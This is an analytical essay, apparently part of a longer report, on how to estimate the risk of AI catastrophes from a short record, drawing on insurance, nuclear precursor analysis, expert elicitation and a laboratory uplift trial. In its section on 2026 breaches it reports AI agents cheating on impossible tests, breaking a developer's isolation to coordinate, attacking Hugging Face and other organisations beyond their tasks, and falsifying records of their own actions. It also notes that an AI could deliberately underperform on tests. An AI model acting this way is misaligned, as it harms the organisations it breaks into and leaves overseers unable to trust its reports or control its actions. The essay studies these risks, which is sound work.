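An insurer's claims records would solve most of these problems, because they include the sum paid, a verified cause, and the number of customers who never claimed, which an analyst needs to turn a count of claims into a rate. No such records exist yet for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) set out to price insurance for agents and had to base the size of losses on 31 public cases. They caution that an expert audit of 300 of their examples, which left 295 labels unchanged, supports the labels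 but not the dollar amounts.

AI has caused losses despite the lack of claims. Coding agents have deleted companies' live databases and wiped users' home directories. Providers often disclaim liability for such damage, and existing cyber policies mainly cover breaches and outages, so customers may bear the loss without filing a claim.

Even a good claims file could mislead, because many customers rely on the same few AI models and one faulty update could hurt all of them at once. Suppose such a common failure has probability q. Xu and colleagues show that as an insurer adds customers, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

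$$q(1-q)\left(\mathbb{E}[Y^{\text{sys}}]-\mathbb{E}[Y^{\text{id}}]\right)^2$$

where E[Y^id] is the average loss per policy without the common failure and E[Y^sys] the average with it. The number of customers does not appear in this expression, so adding more of them cannot remove the risk. Suppose 10,000 customers lose $1,000 each on average in an ordinary year and $50,000 each in a year with a faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening. Four years of claims would miss the update 96% of the time. The insurer would see steady losses of $10 million a year and then, in one year, $500 million. UBS's mortgage securities went bad together in much the same way.

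In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could cover a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some insurers do cover AI failures, and Munich Re has done so since 2018. But an insurer that excludes a risk stops collecting claims data on it, so exclusions will delay the loss history that insurers need to price AI risk.

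### The breaches of 2026

The best-documented serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents that received one looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

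OpenAI first said in July that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A month later, the investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked. An analyst who entered the July explanation in a database would have recorded the wrong cause.

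The later account has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. Seismologists and bankers also had short records, but seismologists did not face this problem, because an earthquake cannot alter a seismograph's readings.

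Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that agents from several providers had reached personal data and confidential records at Indian organisations. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* compares this announcement with the two earlier cases. A senior official said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited, according to The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

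The 2026 cases Atherton lists for Meta and Google are different. An internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it, and Google accused a group of using its Gemini model to build phishing sites. But METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so a short public list for one company is weak evidence that its agents behave better than other companies' agents.

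Attackers may also be using agents deliberately. Townsend (2026) reports in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The security consultant David Kennedy told CNN that agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted its systems, all within 14 minutes. The customer remains unnamed, and nobody has independently verified his account, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026).

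As precursors, the breaches show that agents can exceed their instructions unprompted and that a developer's barriers between agents can fail. They also show that victims may not notice. Neither the Indian organisations nor the three companies in Anthropic's case had detected the intrusions, which the AI developers found in their own reviews. The public record therefore depends on how thoroughly developers look and whether they disclose what they find.

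The breaches are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. At Hugging Face, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. She may be right, but we can't infer the probability of a takeover from that, because the remaining steps could be far harder than the ones these agents managed, or the next agents could find them easy. Her other point, that these agents made little effort to hide and a later group might leave no such warning, is harder to dismiss.

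### Four years without a catastrophe

A California law defines catastrophic risk from AI in terms of events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has shown that an AI system caused such an event in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. The exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly probability of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

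Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of 53%, which hardly anyone believes, and also with a risk of one in a million. They barely help to choose between less extreme estimates either. Suppose an analyst initially considers yearly risks of 1% and 10% equally likely. Four years without a catastrophe would happen 96% of the time if the risk were 1% and 66% of the time if it were 10%, so the analyst should raise the probability of the 1% estimate from 50% to about 59%.

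Counting uses instead of years doesn't tighten the upper bound on next year's risk if use is growing quickly. People have had billions of conversations with AI systems without a catastrophe, so the bound on the risk per conversation is tiny, but the risk next year also depends on how many conversations people will have. If use doubles every year, the past four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of use, and next year alone will contain 16. The upper bound for next year is then 3.2 expected catastrophes, or a 96% chance of at least one.

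The record also covers weaker systems than those in use now. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times as long. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, and cautions that its June figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are not robust. A long horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, does not measure danger, but a system that loses track of a task after a few minutes is unlikely to carry out an attack that takes days.

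An analyst might therefore count only the period since November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach a horizon of about five hours. The table shows how the upper bound changes with what the analyst counts.

| What the analyst counts | Record | 95% upper bound for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Years since late 2022 | None in 4 years | 53% |
| Use, if it doubles every year | None in 15 units, 16 to come | 96% |
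| Years with models that can do five-hour tasks | None in 1 year | 95% |
| Years since late 2022, with one disputed case counted | 1 in 4 years | 75% |

An old record can also overstate the current risk, since developers fix the weaknesses that incidents reveal. Still, the causes of incidents are changing. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents attributed to systems that lacked ability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share attributed to people acting on purpose has risen.

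### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had very few accidents to count. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was running at nearly full power. Operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

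After that accident the NRC set up a programme to estimate accident risk from precursors. In outline, it works like this:

1. Plant operators report equipment failures and other abnormal events, normally within 60 days.
2. Analysts take an *event tree* for the plant, a diagram that starts from a failure, such as the loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system, which either works or doesn't.
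3. They mark every system that failed in the real event as failed, and give the others their usual failure rates. This yields the probability p_i that event i would have gone on to damage the core.
4. They add up these probabilities and divide by T, the number of years that all the reactors have run.

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i$$

Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two generators fails. If the other generator fails once in 50 starts, and operators would then fail to restore power in time once in ten, the event had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core. Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years give an estimated rate of one accident in 50,000 reactor-years. Analysts who knew just that no accident had happened in those 1,000 reactor-years could rule out only rates higher than about one in 330 reactor-years.

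The estimate depends on the event trees. The programme's first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, put the rate of severe core damage between about one per 600 and one per 200 reactor-years. The industry's reviewers disputed the failure rates and arrived at a much lower figure. The trees can also omit an important cause of failure. In the example, the second generator's failure rate comes from ordinary starts, so it would not apply in a tsunami that floods both generators.

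### What AI companies would have to record

AI analysts have records of incidents but no agreed failure rates for the safeguards that remained after each one. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells protection against AI agents' mistakes and misuse, lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. That is about 47 a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of growing into a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 in 21,000 a year. At one in a thousand, it would be nearly 5%. An analyst cannot choose between these figures from the public descriptions.

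Narrowing the range would require companies to report which safeguards failed and which stopped the incident from going further. Only 24% of the incidents on Manifold's list came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, not much longer than American nuclear plants are allowed, but the larger difference is that nuclear plants have to report.

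Analysts would also need to know how many times agents ran with similar tools and permissions and nothing went wrong. Without that number, they could estimate how close an incident came to disaster but not how often such incidents happen. Someone would also have to keep the logs where the agents can't change them, which reactor designers never had to consider.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents to national authorities. Those reports would improve the count of actual harms but could miss many precursors, because an agent that gets past three safeguards and stops at the fourth may do no harm. METR's proposal, which is closer to the nuclear model, is that companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers.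 *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to keep updating scenario-based models as incidents occur, and such logs would also help with that.

But failure rates will be harder to keep current for AI than for reactors. A reactor keeps much the same safety systems for decades, so analysts can pool years of tests of the same type of pump or generator. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that stopped one model 99 times in 100 may not stop the next. They would have to measure the safeguards' failure rates again for each new model.

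## How are AI risks estimated when the loss has never occurred?

Analysts break the catastrophe into parts they can estimate separately, such as how many people would attempt it, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. They take some of these numbers from records of ordinary crime, ask specialists for others and measure a few in experiments. The estimate still depends on the historical record, through the crime statistics and the specialists' experience.

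### From attackers to a yearly loss

SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit, has published one of the most detailed procedures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to hackers who use AI. In their model, the expected yearly loss from one kind of attack is

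$$R = A \times n \times P \times D$$

where A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage when it does. Suppose 100 gangs each attack 20 small companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage each time. The expected loss is $20 million a year.

The team fills in these numbers in six steps:

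1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Existing lists gave 560 possible combinations, and the team modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the attack itself into stages that must all succeed.
3. Estimate the *baseline*, which is the risk from attackers who get no real help from AI.
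4. Pick tests of AI ability as indicators. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. After many repetitions it has a whole distribution of possible yearly losses.

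The fifth step matters because a test score is only an input to a risk estimate, as Touzet and colleagues stress. An AI that solves hacking puzzles does no damage until somebody uses it against a real target.

For the second step the team uses something close to a *fault tree*, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through its causes. (The event trees of the nuclear precursor programme run forwards from the first failure.) If an attacker needs every one of several stages to succeed, their probabilities multiply. If any one of several routes will do, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

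$$P_{\text{all}} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose a gang has a 20% chance of entering a small company's network through a software flaw and a 10% chance of entering with a stolen password. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 28%. The gang must then run its own code on the company's machines, gain an administrator's rights and collect files worth a ransom. The team's best guesses for those three stages were 50%, 70% and 90%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the whole attack about a 9% chance of success.

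The main weakness of such trees is the assumption that events are independent. One cause can affect several parts of a tree at once, as when a flood reaches both of a plant's backup generators. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for the chance of each stage given that the previous one succeeded. They leave out other dependencies, such as the likelihood that more gangs will join in when attacks get easier.

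Most current models assume that their factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, explain this by the number of pairs that might be related, which rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. But some factors are probably related, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimates can also share an error. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or if the AI deliberately does badly, every estimate that relies on its test scores will be too low.

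### How much does AI add?

To estimate the increase, the team asks specialists how likely a gang is to succeed at this stage if a given puzzle is the hardest its AI can solve more than nine times out of ten.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons online and estimated again. A single scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so it required 50 of these estimates from each expert.

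The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. One expert estimated that there would be a third as many attackers with AI as in the baseline without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as people should if they take disagreement seriously, but others hardly did.

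Human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, because the process took so long. For the other eight, the team used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as each of five specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

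The two sets of answers differ tenfold and nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so averaging them wouldn't help much. The instructions told the model that it had been overconfident in the past, which may have made it cautious. Jackson and colleagues also think it is circular to ask an AI how dangerous AI is, particularly as newer systems get better at noticing when people are testing them.

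For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI, and higher again with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6, given repeated attempts, solved nearly all the tasks it tried in Cybench, one of the two tests.

No single factor explained the increases, but modest changes in several factors can multiply into a large one. In the invented example, suppose AI brings in 20% more gangs, lets each gang attempt 50% more attacks, raises the success rate from 5% to 8% and adds 10% to the damage. The yearly loss rises from $20 million to about $63 million, although no factor doubles. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that critics can say which ones are wrong.

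Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried measuring the resources an attack requires instead. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much less those steps take with AI. This avoids guessing the probability that an attack succeeds, but a regulator who learns that an attack now takes 40% fewer resources still has to guess how many more people will try it.

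### Three false estimates out of twelve

Murray and colleagues tested expert review before relying on it. They gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities and the written reasons for them, but had changed three of the probabilities. They warned him that some values might be false but didn't say which.

| Stage of the attack | Real estimate | False estimate | What the reviewer thought |
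|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the company's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files worth a ransom | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cybercrime. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because only one person took the test and he knew he was looking for errors. Two of his objections were so mild that, without the warning, the team might have taken them for ordinary quibbles.

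The published log covers only the three altered stages, so a reader can't tell how often he also objected to the nine real estimates. If he objected only to the three altered ones, the chance of picking them at random would be 1 in 220. If he objected to six of the twelve, the chance that six picked at random would include all three altered ones would be 1 in 11.

The experiment also showed that errors in separate estimates can partly cancel, which the team did not set out to study. The product of the three real estimates is 32%, and the product of the three false ones is 19%. Two of the false estimates were too high and one was far too low. A reviewer who looked only at the final result would have noticed nothing unusual.

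Experts can notice a wrong number because it conflicts with what they have seen, but they are much less likely to notice a missing scenario. The civil engineers behind Japan's 2002 tsunami method would probably have spotted a false height for the 1896 wave, but they included no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima.

### How the past gets back in

Murray and colleagues take the baseline from base rates, past cases and incident reports, then adjust it after expert review. Most of the cybercrime figures come from a period before criminals used AI widely. This is deliberate, because the baseline should describe a world without AI, but that period has ended. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become harder to get as AI spreads, which would make the baseline hard to update.

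The team also used the historical record to choose what the model covers, favouring kinds of attack that had been common and dropping those that seemed unrealistic. It admits that this biases the selection against new combinations, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars, but argues that those are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for ransomware but weaker for a catastrophe, which would probably come from something the model leaves out. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods produce only a lower bound on the total risk, because they add up a selection of scenarios.

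The simulation has a ceiling too. For quantities such as damage, the team fits a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose average is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the lowest value for average damage is $50,000, the most likely $200,000 and the highest $2 million, the mean is $475,000. No draw can exceed $2 million, however many times the simulation runs. A bank's historical simulation has a similar ceiling, but its price record sets the limit rather than an expert's judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and not the full spread of losses, so the ranges probably underestimate the total when the tail is fat. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

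Some of the team's other choices raise the estimate. The team assumes that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, as if every safeguard had failed. It also holds defences fixed, although companies would respond to a wave of attacks, some of them by using AI. These choices may offset the missing scenarios, but nobody has shown that they do.

The method is weakest for risks with no recent cases to count. Murray and colleagues say that a scenario in which people lose control of an AI has no baseline in the usual sense, because it cannot happen without the AI. For biological weapons, they note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the baseline risk. By the rule of three, fifty years without a mass-casualty attack would put that bound at about 6% a year, which is too high to be very useful.

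### Pricing an attack that never happened

Insurers have faced a similar problem. Before September 2001 many American insurers covered terrorism in their commercial policies at no extra charge, because past losses had been small. The attacks of 11 September then cost the industry more than $30 billion. Warren Buffett, whose company owned a large reinsurer, told shareholders the industry had made the mistake of "focusing on experience, rather than exposure". Insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses.

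As part of that programme, insurers have to estimate what invented attacks would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues quote one scenario in full. At 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, a car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. A light wind carries the caesium about 10 km north-east. Each insurer has to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

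No such attack has ever happened, but an insurer can estimate its losses from its own records of the buildings and employees it covers inside the zone. The exercise is also easier than it looks because it mainly involves estimating losses, without estimating how likely the bomb is.

Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI that would also estimate probabilities, which they call *dark speculation*. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate the yearly chance of each catastrophe and the losses it would cause. An agency would add the results to the estimates for events that have happened, publish the total and commission another story, so that fewer possible catastrophes remain unimagined.

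### What speculation adds, and what it assumes

The total uses the same compound Poisson model as ordinary insurance:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\text{observed}} \hat{\lambda}_k \hat{\xi}_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \hat{\lambda}_k \hat{\xi}_k$$

Here λ is the yearly rate of events of type k and ξ is their average cost. If N events were observed in T years, the analyst estimates the rate as N/T and averages the events' costs to get ξ. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers.

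Carpenter and colleagues compare this total with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate and only picks up a share π of each imagined risk, perhaps from casual reading. That analyst's estimate falls short by

$$\sum_{\text{imagined}} (1 - \pi_k)\, \hat{\lambda}_k \hat{\xi}_k$$

Suppose that AI-related fraud already costs $80 million a year and that the underwriters have priced three invented catastrophes:

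| Imagined event | Yearly chance | Cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI update at thousands of firms | 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 1 in 100 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $500 million |

The full estimate is $880 million a year. An analyst who counts only a quarter of the imagined risk gets $280 million, which is $600 million too low by this measure.

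But the measure assumes that the underwriters' figures are correct. Suppose the true chance of the pathogen release is 1 in 100,000, making its expected loss $5 million a year and the correct total $385 million. The speculative estimate is then $495 million too high, while the other is only $105 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues rule out such a case by assuming that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so that mistakes make the estimate less precise but not biased, and that the other analyst can't do better than the underwriters. Both assumptions are reasonable for a warehouse fire, but underwriters have no reality check for an event that has never happened, as Carpenter and colleagues accept.

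The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate, which the rapid change in AI makes doubtful, and that their average loss is finite, to which Taleb would object. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the other analyst learning over time, in which case speculation helps most in the early years. They also warn that people who have spent years imagining disasters may become overconfident and underrate those they have not yet imagined.

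They hope that having to spell out each step will reduce both excessive fear and complacency, because a vague story about the end of humanity may look less likely once somebody has to explain how it happens. But detail can also make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who read about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland rated it about three times as likely as those who read about the break alone, though a combination of events can't be more likely than one of its parts.

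Underwriters could limit the error by using the detailed story only to estimate cost and assigning a probability to the broad class of event. They would estimate how often anyone might set off a radioactive bomb in any large American city, since the chance of one on the street corner and Tuesday described in the story is practically zero.

### Experts who expected slower progress

All these methods depend on specialists, whose record on AI is poor in one respect. They have often underestimated how fast it would improve.

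In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to estimate risks to humanity. The participants were specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on other questions. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, and no outcome will soon show which estimate is more accurate.

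The tournament also had questions with earlier deadlines, including when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. One event proves little on its own, but both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on other tests.

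In a 2025 study, the institute asked biosecurity specialists to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them expected that to happen after 2030, but an AI had already done it by the spring of 2025. If their conditional estimates were right, the risk had risen fivefold years earlier than most of them expected. The historical record could not have shown this increase, because even at 1.5% a year, a decade would pass without such an epidemic 86% of the time.

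In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded from recent test results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. One likely reason is that people judge the next system by the ones they have used. This is the Lucretius problem applied to abilities instead of disasters.

Experts who underestimate how fast AI will progress may still judge its dangers correctly. The SaferAI team partly guards against errors about timing by asking experts what would follow if an AI could solve a given puzzle, without asking when one will. But the experts still have to imagine an AI more capable than any they have worked with. Forecasters can also overestimate the risk by assuming that an AI that does well on a written test will be equally helpful in a laboratory.

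### A test in a real laboratory

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered validation one of the least developed parts of their field. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues see no equivalent for AI catastrophes, and waiting for a catastrophe to test a model would defeat the model's purpose. As a partial remedy, they suggest using randomised trials to test individual steps in the chain of events a model describes.

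In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, randomly assigning them to work with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

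With so few finishers, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The ratio of the two success rates is about 0.8, with a rough 95% range from 0.2 to 2.8. The group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of that group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

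A risk modeller who needs a number for AI's help may still use the 1.4. The table shows, only as an illustration, the effect of applying the same multiplier to several independent steps of a longer project.

| Number of steps | Low end (0.74 per step) | Best estimate (1.4) | High end (2.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 3.8 | 47 |

After four steps, the best estimate is that AI makes the whole project 3.8 times as likely to succeed. But the trial left a range from 0.3, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 47.

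The width of the range depends on how the errors are related. The table's range is based on the assumption that any error in the trial's estimate of AI's help on one step affects the other three estimates in the same way. If the four errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 1.1 to 14. The correct range is probably between these two, since some laboratory skills are alike and others are not.

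The top of the range also requires the novice's chance of success without AI to be 38% or less at each of the four steps, because a multiplier of 2.62 would otherwise push the probability above 100%. The gains may not multiply at all. A person who is good at one task is often good at the next, so AI may mostly help people at stages they would have passed anyway. The trial's direct comparison of finishers, which involved no multiplying, showed no sign of a fourfold gain.

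The trial tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. Murray and colleagues chose written tests over trials as their indicators partly because a trial is expensive and its result applies only to the models it tested. They still hope to check their work against future trials by publishing their predictions in advance.

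## Does the argument from tsunamis and bank losses hold for AI?

The argument holds only partly for AI. A developer that rates an AI catastrophe as unlikely because none has happened is repeating a mistake TEPCO and UBS made. But the two cases don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, and they can't justify every precaution a frightening scenario might suggest.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

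1. A short record can leave out an event that is possible and very large.
2. People at TEPCO and UBS treated the absence of such an event from their records as a reason not to prepare for one.
3. AI has no catastrophe on record, and its record is shorter than either of theirs.
4. Therefore the absence of an AI catastrophe should not lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. Four years without a catastrophe should sharply lower a very high estimate, such as a yearly chance of 50%, but they barely help distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.1%.

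### Would smaller disasters come first?

The first premise follows from the arithmetic of return periods, but it would matter less for AI if large disasters always came after smaller ones. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue for something close to this, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and point out that the misbehaviour of AI agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, a record with no medium-sized AI disasters is more reassuring than a tide gauge record with no large waves.

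Smaller events came first in both older cases, though, and they didn't help people anticipate the larger ones. Mapmakers concluded from the regular earthquakes off Miyagi that the next one would be the usual size. The evidence for continuity in AI also comes mainly from a few months of 2026, when the agents happened to be clumsy.

Small disasters are useful warnings only if people have time to act on them before the next AI system arrives. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group also expects AI to improve without sudden jumps, but it adds that the face of Mount Everest is continuous and nobody would want to ski down it. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) proposes that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it.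 If a company needs two months to build a new model and four to investigate an incident with the old one, the absence of sudden jumps offers little protection.

### The warnings that came to nothing

The second premise is true, with qualifications. TEPCO's managers had other reasons besides the lack of a precedent in the earthquake record, and UBS considered harsher test parameters before discarding them. A more serious problem is that Fukushima and UBS are only two cases, and both ended in disaster. Many other managers must have set aside an alarming study without any harm, but those cases get little attention.

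Some warnings led to expensive mistakes. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disease. In 1978 Japan passed a law to prepare for a great earthquake in the Tokai region that seismologists thought might be close. Nearly half a century later that earthquake has not happened, while earthquakes in Kobe and off Tohoku have killed thousands.

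Kapoor and Narayanan describe two more cases in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a guaranteed way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide. Court rulings and later government decisions removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Criminals did start to use encryption, so this case was more a bad remedy than a false alarm. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed was much narrower.

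Even a full list of warnings that were not followed by a disaster would be hard to interpret. In 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion estimated about a 6% chance of a large tsunami earthquake on any given stretch of the Japan Trench within thirty years. If officials had sent such warnings to a hundred independent sites, and the 6% estimate had been accurate for each, about 94 of the sites would have had no such earthquake in that time.

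A manager who ignored such a warning would therefore usually have looked sensible, but might still have been wrong. TEPCO's shareholders eventually claimed 23.4 trillion yen, or around $150 billion. If the wave would have caused an accident that costly, a 6% chance of the wave represents an expected loss of $9 billion, far more than the cost of watertight doors.

Counting false alarms fairly requires a list of warnings recorded before the outcomes were known, each with a probability and a period. If the warnings were accurate, about six in a hundred of those that gave 6% would come true. Without such a list, we can't tell whether managers who wait for more evidence are usually wrong. The first premise holds either way, because a short record leaves out large events whether or not one later hits the plant.

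### What AI has instead of plate tectonics

TEPCO and UBS went wrong partly by setting aside existing evidence. Seismologists could calculate strain from the speed of the plates, geologists had found the sand left by the flood of 869, and economists had British share prices going back to around 1700. An AI developer can hardly make the same mistake if there is no such evidence.

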